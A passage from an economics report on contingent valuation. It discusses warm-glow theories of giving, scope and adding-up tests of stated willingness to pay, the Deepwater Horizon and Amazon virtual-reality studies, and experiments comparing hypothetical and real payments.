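Warm glow may also be weaker than its popularity as an explanation suggests. In *Why Do People Give?*, Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie measured crowding out in an experiment when other people gave little and when they gave a lot. Crowding out was smaller when others gave more, as Andreoni's model predicts, but warm glow was weak and altruism explained most of the giving.

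### The outcome and the act of giving

Bishop uses the model to separate what a donor would pay for the outcome from what she would pay for the act of giving. His example is a fund that protects grizzly bears. He first supposes that the fund turns her away and someone else gives the same amount in her place. If she would pay something for this to happen, she values the extra protection itself. He then supposes that she donates but another donor withdraws an equal amount, so the bears gain nothing. Anything she would still pay for the chance to give is warm glow.

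A pure altruist values only the outcome, a pure egoist values only the act, and an impure altruist values both. The table shows what each might pay for a small and a large programme. It assumes that the act is worth $40 to anyone who values it, that the outcome is worth $10 at the small scale and $30 at the large one, and that the two values add up.

| Type of person | Value of the act | Value of the outcome (small, large) | WTP (small, large) |
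|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | $0 | $10, $30 | $10, $30 |
| Impure altruist | $40 | $10, $30 | $50, $70 |
| Pure egoist | $40 | $0, $0 | $40, $40 |

Only the egoist offers exactly the same amount whatever the number of bears, because her utility depends on x and g but not on Y. Both kinds of altruist will pay more for the larger programme unless the smaller one already gives them all the protection they want. Bishop credits this result to Chilton and Hutchinson's *A note on the warm glow of giving and scope sensitivity* (2000). He adds that equal answers from egoists would not count as a failed scope test, since the two programmes are worth the same to them.

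Bishop reaches the same conclusion for taxes. Suppose a voter with income I would pay a tax of t if a referendum passed, while everyone else would pay a total of S. She votes yes if

V(I − t, S, t) > V(I, 0, 0),

where V is her wellbeing. The tax appears twice on the left because it reduces her income and because she may enjoy or resent paying it. In a scope test, the larger programme has a larger S, but the researchers draw her own tax from the same range of amounts. An egoist ignores S and votes the same way on both programmes. Anyone who cares about bears is more likely to support the larger one.

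It is doubtful, however, that taxes produce any glow. Carson points out that Andreoni's model includes no glow from anonymous tax payments. He adds that, with several public goods, any such glow would have to come from paying tax itself, whether or not the government provided anything in return. Bishop knows of only one experiment on the question, by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston, and it found no sign that people enjoyed or disliked paying taxes towards a public good. Bishop suspects that the effect may be negative, in which case surveys that use taxes would understate what people would pay by other means.

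In Evren and Minardi's (2011) theory, a person who experiences warm glow values the freedom to be selfish, even when she plans to be generous. A compulsory tax takes that freedom away, which would explain why taxes might not produce warm glow. But a voter is still free to reject the tax, so she could get a glow from voting yes, even if paying the bill later gives her none.

### Mixed motives in a sample of ordinary size

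Bishop concludes that warm glow would make scope tests fail only if egoism were a dominant motive for a large share of respondents. That would be true if surveys measured willingness to pay (WTP) exactly, but real surveys can easily miss a modest difference in WTP between quantities.

Suppose everyone in a survey is an impure altruist like the one in the table, so that average WTP is $50 for the small programme and $70 for the large one. Each group has 285 people and the standard deviation is $170, roughly as in the bird survey. The standard error of the gap is then

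170 × √(2/285) ≈ $14.

The observed gap would have to reach about $28 to be statistically significant, so about seven surveys out of ten would fail to detect a true gap of $20. Researchers would need about 1,130 people in each group to detect it in four surveys out of five. A survey can therefore fail a scope test quite easily even when everyone in the population cares about the outcome.

The glow also makes people look less responsive to quantity than they are. If the large programme saves 100 times as many birds as the small one, the value of the outcome in this example has a scope elasticity of 0.24. Adding $40 of glow to both amounts reduces the elasticity to 0.07, which is low enough to fit the bird survey.

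But even a large glow could not have hidden a strong response to the number of birds. The bird survey's data are compatible with an increase in the average payment of at most about $37 between 2,000 and 200,000 birds. If respondents had valued birds in proportion to their number, the additional 198,000 would have been worth 99 times as much as the first 2,000, so the first 2,000 could have accounted for at most about 37 cents of the $80 average. That would make respondents almost pure egoists. Otherwise, the value they placed on the birds themselves must have risen much more slowly than the number of birds. Warm glow could then explain why the averages were so high for a small number of birds, but the weak response to quantity would need another explanation.

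### Whether the glow grows with the good achieved

So far, the glow has depended only on what a person gives, but someone might feel better about helping to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. Nyborg (2008) allows for this in *I Don't Want to Hear About it*, with an example about clean air, which benefits people with asthma.

In the standard model, a healthy donor's glow depends only on her own gift, so she gives the same amount however many people have asthma and however effectively her money cleans the air. Nyborg contrasts this with "consequentialist warm glow", which depends on how much good the donor believes her gift does, so she gives more if she learns that more people will benefit. Nyborg also describes a duty-oriented donor, who feels worse the further her gift falls short of what she thinks she ought to give. This donor also gives more when gifts do more good, because she then thinks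 she ought to give more.

This qualifies the result that egoists' payments must be flat. Someone who cares nothing about asthma itself could still pay more to help more people, because it would make her feel better. Passing a scope test therefore does not rule out warm glow in this broader sense. Harrison's complaint that the hypothesis can fit any result applies here too, but Nyborg's versions make different predictions about information. People with a consequentialist glow will seek cheap information about what their gifts achieve. Duty-oriented people may pay to avoid it, because it could show that they ought to give more.

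Nyborg cites an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which people chose between two divisions of money without knowing how much the other person would get from each. They could find out for free by pressing a button, but only about half did, and people chose more selfishly than when they were told the consequences from the start. Some people apparently prefer not to know how much good they could do. This may help explain why donors don't look for information about scale, although survey respondents are shown the number.

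A consequentialist glow might also stay flat as a project grows if it depends on what one person's money achieves. If cleaning a pond costs $1,000, a gift of $20 cleans a fiftieth of a pond whether the project covers 10 ponds or 80. In the bird survey, however, the same netting over the same ponds saved 2,000 birds in one version and 200,000 in the largest, so a dollar appeared to save 100 times as many. Respondents with a consequentialist glow should have felt better about paying for the largest version, but the flat averages suggest that few did.

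Payments also depend on whether supporting a second cause adds more glow. If every good cause gives a person $40 of glow, she should gain as much from supporting the second cause in a survey as from the first. Nunes and Schokkaert consider the opposite case, in which supporting two programmes together produces no more glow than supporting either one alone.

With the numbers used earlier, a person would pay $40 for the glow and $10 for each programme's outcome, so she would pay $50 for one small programme and $60 for two similar ones. If she divided the $60 equally, each programme would get $30, even though she would pay $50 for either by itself. Warm glow would have produced regular embedding. Bishop maintains that nothing in the theory predicts such a drop when people pay through taxes. He is right if taxes give no glow, but if they do, a glow that is used up by the first programme would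 produce the drop.

Interis and Haab (2014), in *Overheating Willingness to Pay*, found some evidence that the glow does run out. They surveyed 532 Ohio residents and asked a random subset whether they would accept higher petrol prices for a cleaner mix of fuels. Respondents later rated, from 0 to 10 and in random order, their own environmental image and that of a hypothetical person who gave a stated amount to offset carbon emissions. Interis and Haab divided the difference between the two ratings by the difference between the two people's contributions, and used the result to estimate how much glow each respondent would get per dollar.

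Only people who had previously been less focused on the environment seemed to get a glow from saying yes. Interis and Haab infer that each additional good deed produces less glow than the one before. The less focused group would pay 99 cents a gallon more than the environmentally focused group with the glow included, but 14 cents less without it.

This measure is indirect, because thinking well of a stranger who donates is different from enjoying one's own donation. The survey also asked only about price increases of 5 or 10 percent, so an estimate as large as 99 cents depends heavily on the statistical model. Kahneman and Ritov's study offers contrary evidence, since its museum visitors named amounts as large for later causes as for earlier ones.

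### Good feelings without payment

Many critics who use the phrase "warm glow" mean what Bishop calls the good-feelings hypothesis, in which people get pleasure from naming a generous amount without paying anything. He finds the idea in Diamond and Hausman's remark about unlimited large answers, Plott's reference to the satisfaction people get from expressing their views, and Krupnick and Adamowicz's comment about wanting to appear "public spirited".

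In Andreoni's model, every dollar a person gives is a dollar she cannot spend on herself, so she stops when the glow and the outcome from another dollar of giving are no longer worth the sacrifice. Under the good-feelings hypothesis, cost does not limit the amount in this way.

Either warm glow or moral satisfaction could make payments ignore quantity, provided the satisfaction does not itself depend on quantity. The price should matter only if people think they might have to pay it. In the yes-or-no survey on oil spills, far fewer people agreed to pay high prices than low ones, so many respondents evidently took the cost seriously. Good feelings more plausibly explain the answers of those who accepted even the highest price, unless they took the price as a hint about value.

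Bishop argues that the hypothesis does not apply to most well-designed modern surveys, which tell respondents that the results could influence a real decision and that they would then have to pay. If people believe this, he says, the good feelings are no longer free. But they may still cost very little. Suppose a programme with a $100 tax would leave a respondent $50 worse off, and she thinks her answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether it goes ahead. Saying yes then has an expected cost of half a cent, so she should say yes if doing so gives her even a penny's worth of pleasure.

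The same reasoning applies to a real referendum, where one vote is also very unlikely to decide the result. If good feelings distort survey answers in this way, they may also distort votes. A survey could then predict a referendum accurately without measuring what the programme is worth to voters.

### Removing the glow from the answers

Nunes and Schokkaert's correction for warm glow used a 1997 survey that asked 1,678 Portuguese households about protecting the Alentejo Natural Park, on the country's south-west coast, from tourist development. One group considered protecting the wilderness areas, another the recreation areas and a third both. The average WTP was 9,800 escudos for the wilderness areas, 7,600 for the recreation areas and 9,300 for both. The differences were not statistically significant, so the survey failed its scope test.

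The respondents also said how far they agreed with 26 statements about nature and giving. Nunes and Schokkaert used factor analysis, which looks for sets of statements that people tend to answer alike, and identified three motives: enjoying the park, wanting nature to exist and warm glow. The warm glow statements included ones about feeling happy with oneself after donating and finding it hard to turn away people who beg. In all three groups of respondents, people with higher warm glow scores were willing to pay more.

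The researchers then calculated what respondents would have paid if they had been like "Mr. Scrooge", who completely disagrees with all five main statements about glow. The working paper calls these amounts "dry", and the version published in 2003, Nunes and Schokkaert's *Identifying the warm glow effect in contingent valuation*, calls them "cold". The averages fell to about 3,500 and 2,700 escudos for the two separate programmes and to 6,000 for both together. These are the amounts that passed the scope and adding-up tests.

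This apparently strong evidence that warm glow had hidden an ordinary response to scope depends on the model removing much more glow from the separate programmes than from the combined one. The model reduced the averages for the separate programmes by about 63 percent overall, but the average for both together by only about 35 percent. It did so because a one-point increase in the glow score was associated with a 71 percent increase in WTP for the wilderness and a 57 percent increase for the recreation areas, but only a 27 percent increase for both.

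Nunes and Schokkaert tested whether the effect of warm glow differed between the programmes and found no significant difference. They concluded that people get the same satisfaction from each escudo they contribute, whatever it pays for. But if the effect were the same, their model would reduce all three averages by about the same proportion, and protecting both areas would still be worth no more than protecting the wilderness alone. The success of the corrected scope test therefore depends on a difference that their test did not confirm.

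It is also unclear how much of what they removed was warm glow. One of the five main statements was that the respondent's family likes to contribute to good causes such as protecting the environment. People who agree with it are likely to offer more for a nature park whatever their motive.

The means of payment gives another reason for doubt. Some respondents considered a voluntary contribution and others a tax. If the glow comes from giving freely, people should have offered more as a contribution than as a tax, but they offered no more for any of the programmes and about 30 percent less for the recreation areas. People may have offered smaller contributions because they hoped others would pay, and this may have hidden a glow. Nunes and Schokkaert call their results on scope provisional, though they consider the evidence that glow affects WTP fairly robust.

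### Whether the glow counts as a benefit

Even a perfect measure of warm glow would not settle whether a government should subtract it. Bishop thinks surveys should try to include it, because a person who enjoys contributing is better off for it. Nunes and Schokkaert note that Kenneth Arrow's theory of social choice supports this view, since it lets people rank outcomes by any standards they consider relevant, moral or selfish. They also concede that their correction could be useful to people who think altruistically motivated payments do not belong in a cost-benefit analysis. The NOAA panel wanted surveys to exclude warm glow from their estimates.

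Nyborg gives a philosophical reason for leaving warm glow out, which is that the satisfaction of doing good should not be part of the definition of "good". If saving birds is worthwhile only because people enjoy saving them, it is hard to say what they are enjoying. But she also finds it hard to claim that this satisfaction is less real than other benefits, and she does not try to settle the question.

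Both sides could accept Interis and Haab's point that including the glow is correct only if people would get the same glow from the actual payment as from answering the survey. If a survey asks about a special contribution but the government uses money it has already collected, people may never experience the glow that raised their answers. The government could approve a programme that costs more than it is worth. Bishop likewise wants the survey to use the means of payment that the government would use.

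Whether the government counts the glow can decide whether a programme goes ahead. Suppose the small programme in the earlier table would cost each household $45. An impure altruist values it at $50 with the glow and $10 without it, so it passes a cost-benefit test only if the glow counts. Counting the glow matters much less for the choice between the small programme and the large one. If both produce the same $40 of glow, the large programme is worth $20 more to her either way, and it is the better choice if it costs her less than $20 extra.

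## How much stated payments rise with quantity

A government choosing between a small programme and a large one needs to know how much more people would pay for the large one. Each explanation of why stated payments stay about the same as quantity rises predicts a different result when researchers describe the good clearly, make the programme believable and ask about a tax that people think they might really owe.

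If faulty questions explain why stated payments ignore quantity, better questions should make payments rise with it, but they should make no difference if people are paying for a satisfaction that feels the same at every scale. People who want both the satisfaction and the result should pay somewhat more for a larger amount. On the attitude view, people respond to quantity when a number is prominent or when they can compare two amounts, and only weakly when each person sees one amount. Passing a scope test, which means finding that payments rise with quantity, therefore rules out very little. The size of the increase and whether respondents saw one amount or several are more informative.

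### The record of scope tests

In 1997, Carson answered the critics with a list containing 31 surveys that asked separate groups about different amounts of a good. The groups' answers differed at the 10 percent significance level in all of the surveys, at the 5 percent level in most and at the 0.1 percent level in many. Nineteen surveys concerned goods with substantial passive-use value, such as sea turtles, wetlands and debris on distant beaches. Carson found no sign that people responded less to the scope of these goods than to that of goods they use.

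The most convincing entries are two large surveys that Carson helped run, both with in-person interviews and extensive visual aids. One asked Australians about protecting the Kakadu Conservation Zone and gave separate groups different accounts of the damage that development would cause. The other compared two plans for speeding the recovery of damaged natural resources. In both, chance alone would produce such a large difference in stated payments less than once in a thousand surveys. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot respond to scope when they think about places they will never visit. But a small p-value can come from a large sample or a large effect, so it does not show how much more people offered.

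Most of the 31 surveys were not designed to test scope. The researchers varied the programme to compare policies, which makes it less likely that they reworked their questionnaires until the answers differed. However, the list includes only surveys that passed. Carson says that only "a handful" of surveys did not clearly pass, but he gives no number, so his review does not provide an exact pass rate.

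He also counts some mixed results as passes. Two entries are critics' surveys that he or a colleague reanalysed. Three others found no significant increase for the largest programme they described, including the survey on Kentucky's horse farms. The result also sometimes depended on how the question was asked. A Norwegian survey on acid rain tended to find significant differences when interviewers raised the price step by step, but not when respondents picked an amount from a card.

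A later review, published by Burrows and colleagues in 2017, found that 27 of 59 studies of nonuse values failed a scope test comparing separate groups, according to *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025). Seven of 11 studies of forests showed scope insensitivity.

Up to 32 of the 59 studies passed a scope test, at least in part. If people never responded to scope and every test used the 5 percent level, about three would have passed by chance. To get 32 passes by chance, researchers would have had to run about 640 surveys and leave nearly all the failures out of the record. Payments evidently rise with scope in many surveys.

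The 27 failures are harder to interpret, because a modest response often goes undetected in samples as small as the bird survey's. The roughly even split between passes and failures could therefore mean that only good surveys produce answers that respond to quantity, or that people respond modestly in almost every survey but many samples are too small to show it.

### Features that go with a larger response

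Carson attributes the failures mainly to small samples, poor questionnaires and interviews by telephone or in shopping malls. Later researchers have tried to find out which features matter. Lopes and Kipperberg's 2020 review, as Chung summarises it, groups the explanations for weak responses into four types: each additional unit is worth less, respondents know little about the good, they get satisfaction from contributing, or the survey presents the good badly.

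Some evidence supports the second and fourth of these. Chung cites three studies in which people who knew more about the environment distinguished better between amounts. Ojea and Loureiro found that results can depend on whether a survey gives the change as an absolute quantity or as a share of the total, which is relevant to the percentages in the bird survey. Graphs and risk ladders (diagrams that place a small risk among more familiar ones) have modestly reduced scope insensitivity, but it often remains.

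In a 2017 survey on coastal erosion in New Zealand, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh showed some respondents text and still pictures, and others videos of a computer-generated coast. The videos made people slightly more responsive to how much sand dune a programme would restore, but not to the length of a sea wall. A longer wall may have been harder to see than a larger dune. Defenders of surveys can say that the videos helped people understand the dunes, and supporters of the attitude view can say that the videos made the size of the dunes more prominent.

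Carson refutes some critics' claim that contingent valuation always produces an answer of about $30. The averages Carson cites range from 65 cents, for a plan to let Florida anglers catch more pompano, to $5,000, for a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. But this variation between goods does not show that people respond to the amount of any one good, because people also have stronger attitudes to their own arthritis than to pompano. Smith and Osborne's review of estimates for visibility in national parks is more relevant, because it compared different improvements in the same kind of good and found that the estimates varied systematically with the size of the improvement.

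### Why a pass does not satisfy the critics

In *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012) argued that the usual scope test is the wrong test, because a statistically significant increase in payments may still be inadequate. The NOAA panel had warned against "inadequate responsiveness". They looked for studies that would let them judge the size of the response and found only three. Two of these had reported inadequate responses. The third, Chapman and colleagues' 2009 survey on water pollution, had passed its scope test, but Desvousges, Mathews and Train argued that diminishing value or substitution could not explain how small its response was.

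They recommended wider use of Diamond's adding-up test, which uses respondents' own answers as the standard. Suppose surveyors ask three groups different questions in the county with 80 polluted ponds described earlier.

| Group | What the group hears first | What it values | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing has been decided | 10 northern ponds | $20 |
| B | The 10 northern ponds will be cleaned, and each household will pay $20 for it | The other 70 ponds | $15 |
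| C | Nothing has been decided | All 80 ponds | $35 |

These answers pass because $20 and $15 add up to $35. They would fail if group C offered only $22, because residents would then be valuing the other 70 ponds at $15 when asked about them directly, but adding only $2 for them as part of a package. Diminishing value could not explain the gap, since group B already had the northern ponds in mind when it said $15.

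A survey that looks bad can also pass the test. If groups A and C both offered $20 and group B offered nothing, the answers would be consistent, and the county would learn that its residents want only 10 clean ponds.

Group B needs the introduction because without it, residents might say that the 70 ponds are worth $33, imagining a county with no clean ponds. The two parts would then add up to $53, compared with $35 for the whole, even though nobody had been inconsistent.

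Tests of magnitude can also depend on assumptions about what people value. Carson reports that Smith, Osborne and Hanemann objected to Diamond's use of the bird survey as an example. Diamond's calculation treats preventing 2,000 birds from dying in oil as equivalent to adding 2,000 birds to the population, but someone who is upset by birds dying in oil would not consider them equivalent.

### The test on river and lake quality

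Chapman and colleagues replied that the critics had misread their scenarios. Their survey had two versions, which allowed an ordinary scope test. The critics had treated the difference between the two versions' averages as the value of a third programme and judged it too small, although no respondent had been asked to value that programme. Chapman and colleagues concluded that the critics' standard cannot be applied to their study or to the great majority of others.

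By then the critics had run their own test, which Desvousges, Mathews and Train reported in *An Adding-up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality* (2015). They gave the 2009 questionnaire to a new sample and added three scenarios, so that separate groups valued either a whole package of water improvements or one of its four parts. Each respondent saw one of six prices, from $10 to $405, and said whether they would pay it. Estimated willingness to pay totaled $610 for the four parts, compared with $201 for the whole package. The critics concluded that either the method had not produced truthful answers or people's true preferences conflict with standard economic theory.

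Whitehead (2017), in *A Comment on "An Adding Up Test on Contingent Valuations of River and Lake Quality"*, denies that this was an adding-up test. The critics describe the parts as valued "incrementally", each on top of the ones before, but Whitehead says the questionnaire never clearly told people that they already had the earlier parts and had paid for them. If so, respondents were like residents who value 70 ponds without hearing about the other 10, and the parts should add up to more than the whole. The critics had simulated the effect of having less money left and found it small, but Whitehead points out that they did not allow for one improvement substituting for another.

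If Whitehead is right about what respondents understood, they valued an average part at about $150 and all four together at $201. Assuming the parts were roughly equal in size, four times as much improvement raised WTP by about a third, which is a scope elasticity of 0.2. His objection may show that the respondents were consistent, but their response to scope would still be weak.

He also objects to the quality of the data. The share of people willing to pay for the whole package rose from 61 percent at $45 to 69 percent at $80, although it should fall as the price rises. Only 172 people valued the whole package, or about 29 at each price, and they came from an inexpensive online panel whose members had volunteered. The 2009 survey had used in-person interviews with a large random sample. The critics answered that such surveys often find price ranges where the share barely changes and many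 people who accept high prices, and that the 2009 data show both patterns too.

With data this uneven, the estimate depends on how the analyst fits a curve to the answers. Whitehead first reproduced the critics' result with a cautious method that ignores anything people might pay above the highest price. He then tried three other methods.

| Method | Sum of the parts minus the whole | t-statistic | Whitehead's verdict |
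|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bound mean, as the critics estimated it | $409 | not given | Fails |
| Mean, allowing negative values | $168 | 1.12 | Passes |
| Mean, positive values only | $680 | 2.85 | Fails |
| Median | $187 | 1.05 | Passes |

The two passes are weak evidence that the parts add up, because the estimates are too imprecise to reveal a failure. The first has a 95 percent interval from about −$125 to $460, which includes the critics' figure of $409. The estimate based on medians has a further problem, because medians need not add up even when every individual is consistent. In all four rows the parts are worth more than the whole, and Whitehead attributes the passes to poor data and wide intervals.

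In a reply to a further response from the critics, Whitehead (2024) accepts that his comment contained one mistake but says that correcting it does not change his conclusions. He rejects another 11 alleged mistakes, saying they are mostly standard practice.

Even a well-run adding-up test might fail for reasons unrelated to public goods. Whitehead notes that laboratory researchers have had trouble getting values for ordinary market goods to add up. An official would still need to know whether to use $201 or $610.

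*Plausible responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) instead proposes using the scope elasticity to judge whether a response is large enough to matter economically. This measure needs only two groups of respondents, doesn't ask them to imagine a history, and distinguishes an increase of 5 percent from one of 500 percent. Whitehead's working paper of the same title also objects to the cost of the adding-up test. Unlike that test, however, the elasticity has no standard for how large it should be.

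### The survey on the Gulf of Mexico spill

Whitehead traces the renewed interest in adequacy to another oil spill, in 2010, when an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig released oil from a BP well into the Gulf of Mexico. The US government commissioned a national survey of what households would pay to prevent similar damage. The team included Bishop, Boyle, Carson, Chapman and Hanemann, and published its results in *Science* in 2017.

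Respondents considered a programme to prevent another such spill, paid for by a one-time tax. One group read about oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips. A separate group read about those injuries and also about injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, snails, young fish and young sea turtles. The average household would pay at least $136 to prevent the smaller set of injuries and $153 to prevent the larger. The larger figure, multiplied by the number of US households, came to $17.2 billion.

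The researchers reported that the answers were consistent with economic theory, and stated payments did rise, from $136 to $153. But that is only 12.5 percent more for a list of injuries that added several kinds of animal, including some of the most popular. Nobody can calculate a scope elasticity from this result, because marshes, birds and dolphins have no common unit. Someone who already assumed that a huge spill would kill dolphins would also have learned little from the longer list, since both groups were considering the same type of accident.

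An adding-up test could have helped here. A third group would have been told that a programme to prevent the smaller set of injuries was already in place and paid for, then asked what they would pay to protect the dolphins, turtles and corals as well. An answer near $17 would have supported the survey, and an answer near $100 would have counted heavily against it. But the group would have had to believe that a programme could stop oil from killing birds without also stopping it from killing dolphins.

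### The Amazon study

Vincent Chung of the London School of Economics tested whether a vivid presentation helps people respond to scale. In a preregistered experiment between December 2024 and April 2025, participants watched nine minutes of footage of sloths, rivers, indigenous communities and logging in the Amazon rainforest. Some wore a virtual-reality headset in a room at 32°C and 70 percent humidity, with the smell of rain on soil. Others watched the same footage as ordinary video on a tablet. A satellite view then zoomed in and out to show how much forest two conservation programmes would protect.

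Each participant stated the most they would donate to protect 20 percent of the Amazon and the most they would donate to protect 50 percent, in random order. For half of them, one of the two answers, picked at random, became a real donation to the conservation charity WWF. Chung removed 26 people who gave a protest zero, 14 who finished too quickly and three who offered more than £100, leaving 246. About two-thirds were students.

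| Presentation and type of donation | 20 percent of the forest | 50 percent of the forest | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, hypothetical | £10.34 | £17.53 | 0.64 |
| Video, real | £2.27 | £3.56 | 0.53 |
| Headset, hypothetical | £12.00 | £21.35 | 0.62 |
| Headset, real | £2.33 | £4.03 | 0.58 |

People offered around five times as much when no money was at stake, but their offers rose with quantity by a similar proportion. The headset made no significant difference to that proportion. Chung's regressions, which combine real and hypothetical donations, give elasticities of 0.58 for video and 0.59 for the headset. Applying the formula given earlier to the simple averages gives 0.56 and 0.62.

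Chung concludes that visual presentations can overcome scope insensitivity. The experiment showed that a headset adds little to a good video, but no group read an ordinary written description, so it cannot show that the video improved on text. More importantly, every participant valued both programmes. Even under the attitude account, people should notice quantity when they value two programmes together, so the result gives little evidence about whether separate groups would respond to quantity.

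The rainforest study does weaken one part of the attitude account. In the earlier panda study, people who saw an appealing picture ignored the number of animals, seemingly because they relied on feeling instead of calculation. In the rainforest study, participants with a headset were significantly more moved than those who watched the video, yet they responded just as much to the size of the programme. Within the headset group, people who reported stronger emotion did not respond significantly more or less to size than others. Those who felt more as if they were really in the forest responded more to size, with elasticities rising from about 0.01 at the lowest rating to 0.75 at the highest. These comparisons were exploratory, and more attentive people may have both felt more present and read the map more carefully.

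The averages also fit a mixture of warm glow and concern for the forest. Across real and hypothetical donations, the headset group offered an average of £7.20 for 20 percent and £12.76 for 50 percent. A fixed £3.50 for the pleasure of giving, plus about 18.5 pence for each percentage point of forest, would produce both figures. Ordinary preferences without warm glow would also produce them if each additional part of the forest is worth less than the one before.

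Average payments for two quantities are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, but adding a third, much smaller programme could be. With a fixed glow, the predicted average for 5 percent of the forest is about £4.40, compared with about £3.00 on a constant-elasticity curve through the same two averages. Detecting warm glow therefore requires asking about very small amounts, where a fixed payment would make up most of the total.

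### The range of elasticities

Chung cites scope elasticities for environmental goods between 0.15 and 0.88, from Whitehead's 2016 paper and a 2024 study by Kipperberg and colleagues. Someone who would pay $100 for one amount of a good would pay $141 for ten times as much if the elasticity were 0.15, and about $760 if it were 0.88. The survey elasticities calculated with the report's formula or estimated by Chung span much of the same range.

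| Survey | How people saw the amounts | Increase in quantity | Increase in payment | Scope elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | Separately | 100 times | 10 percent | 0.02 |
| Birds, thinking aloud | Separately | 100 times | about double | 0.15 |
| One wilderness area and all 57 | Separately | about 10 times | 176 percent | 0.44 |
| Amazon, video and headset | Together | 2.5 times | 67 to 77 percent | 0.58 to 0.59 |

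The highest elasticity comes from the survey in which people saw both amounts, as the attitude view predicts. But the elasticities also fall as the gap between the quantities widens. Payments rose by between a tenth and a little under double the original amount, whether the quantity was two and a half times as large or a hundred times as large. People may have added something because the programme was larger, without considering how much larger. Four results on three goods cannot establish this, and a good whose additional units decline steeply in value could produce the same pattern.

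If people paid only for a moral satisfaction that felt the same at every scale, the elasticity would be zero. Only the original bird survey comes close to zero, so this cannot be the general explanation, although it might still describe some people or some goods. A fixed glow combined with concern for the outcome can produce any of the figures in the table, but the higher figures limit how large the glow can be. In the Amazon study, the glow could account for about half of the average offer for the smaller programme if each percentage point of forest is worth the same, and for less if each additional point is worth less than the last.

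The defenders are right that surveys can get payments to rise with quantity, even for goods that people will never use. They have less support for the claim that these increases measure what people want. Chung calls elasticities from 0.15 to 0.88 "empirically plausible", but that range comes from survey results and reflects any faults the surveys share. A government could reach opposite decisions about a larger programme depending on which end of the range it used.

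## Whether the pattern persists when people pay real money

Except for some of the donations in Chung's Amazon experiment, nobody had to pay the amounts in the scope tests described so far. Someone who says she would pay $25 for the birds, without having to pay it, may be enjoying a good feeling for free. If people still pay about the same for a little good as for a lot when they have to use their own money, that free feeling cannot be the reason. Andreoni's warm glow still could be, because people pay for it when they give.

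Experiments with private goods remove moral satisfaction, since few people get it from buying themselves a dessert. If people value desserts as inconsistently as they value lakes and rescue equipment, the inconsistency can arise without moral satisfaction. Moral satisfaction might still cause it in surveys about lakes, but the inconsistency alone would no longer be evidence for that.

### The effect of having to pay

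Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay. Bishop considers it well established that people name larger amounts when a survey stresses that the payment is hypothetical. According to *Self-image and valuation of moral goods*, the gap is sometimes very large and sometimes absent, largely because people enjoy seeing themselves as moral. A person can feel generous by saying she would give £20 to protect a rainforest, but not by saying she would pay £20 for a meal. If this is right, the gap should be largest for good causes.

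This is close to the good-feelings hypothesis, and it could explain why hypothetical offers are high. Chung's results can be used to roughly test whether it also explains why they rise so little with scale. Among people who watched the video, real donations averaged £1.29 more for the larger programme than for the smaller one. If free good feelings added the same amount to every hypothetical offer, those offers should also have risen by about £1.29, but they rose by £7.19. In the headset groups, real donations rose by £1.70 and hypothetical offers by £9.35.

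The hypothetical offers were at least as sensitive to scale as the real ones, which counts against the idea that people ignore scale because hypothetical offers let them feel good without paying. But each participant valued both programmes, and someone who exaggerates one answer may exaggerate the other in proportion to stay consistent. Having a separate group value each programme would avoid this problem.

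Some evidence also supports Bishop's argument that good feelings are no longer free once respondents think they might have to pay. He cites studies published between 2006 and 2014 in which hypothetical bias disappeared when the questions were well designed, gave people an incentive to answer honestly and were consequential, meaning that the answers could affect a real decision.

These studies support him on the size of the payments, because people who could still feel generous without paying should have named more than they would really pay. The studies are less relevant to scope, because a consequential survey could correctly predict that people will pay almost the same for a small programme as for a large one. Agreement between the survey and real payments would then show that people do ignore quantity when they pay.

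### Meals, pens and vaccinations

Experimenters often measure what private goods are worth to people with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak devised in 1964. A participant states the most she would pay for a voucher, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the voucher at that price. Otherwise she keeps her money. She can do no better than state what the voucher is really worth to her. If it is worth £4 to her, she may have to buy it for £4.50 if she says £5, or miss the chance to buy it for £3.50 if she says £3.

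Bateman, Munro and colleagues (1997), in *Does Part–Whole Bias Exist?*, used this procedure with vouchers for a main course, a dessert or both at a local restaurant. Participants paid real money, and the values they gave the parts consistently added up to more than the value they gave the whole. Bateman and colleagues report that the traditional explanations would not have predicted this result, although a diner who is full after the main course has an ordinary reason to want dessert less. They suspected that people's preferences have some basic property that conventional economic theory leaves out.

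Clark and Friesen (2006), in *The Causes of Order Effects in Contingent Valuation Surveys*, used three bundles, each containing the one before. The smallest was 10 small containers of orange juice, the next added five pens and some correction tape, and the largest also included a disposable camera. Participants valued each bundle as an alternative to the others, so they had no reason to think that buying one would leave them with less money for the next or less need of it. This excludes the explanations Carson gives for regular embedding. Even so, the order in which people saw the bundles significantly affected the values they placed on goods for their own use.

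Other participants valued the same bundles knowing that the goods would go to charities. If moral satisfaction causes embedding, embedding should have appeared in this condition, but Clark and Friesen found no significant order effect.

This result is awkward for Kahneman and Knetsch, but it does not establish that charity makes people more consistent. An effect can be significant in one condition and not in the other by chance. People may also value donated goods differently. Someone buying juice for a charity might go by its shop price, which gives her a steadier answer than guessing how much she would enjoy 10 containers herself. Testing for an order effect also does not test sensitivity to scope, because participants could have been consistent about order while paying only slightly more for the largest bundle than for the smallest.

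Shiell and Gold (2002) found a similar result for vaccinations, though without real payments. In *Contingent valuation in health care and the persistence of embedding effects*, they surveyed people about paying for vaccinations and interviewed them about their answers. Embedding persisted after they controlled for its known causes, even among respondents who could see that their own answers were anomalous. The interviews revealed various reasons, and Shiell and Gold suggest that some people's preferences may simply be incomplete. That would mean these respondents had not decided what a vaccination was worth to them before the survey, and still had not after answering it.

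More information might help an undecided person make up her mind. In *The Effect of Cost and Value Information on Embedding in Contingent Valuation*, Spackman (2006) surveyed 120 university students about vaccines and gave half of them additional information about value and cost. On average, students in both groups gave the vaccines separate values that added up to more than their value for the vaccines together. Fewer students did this in the group with more information, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Spackman recommended a larger study.

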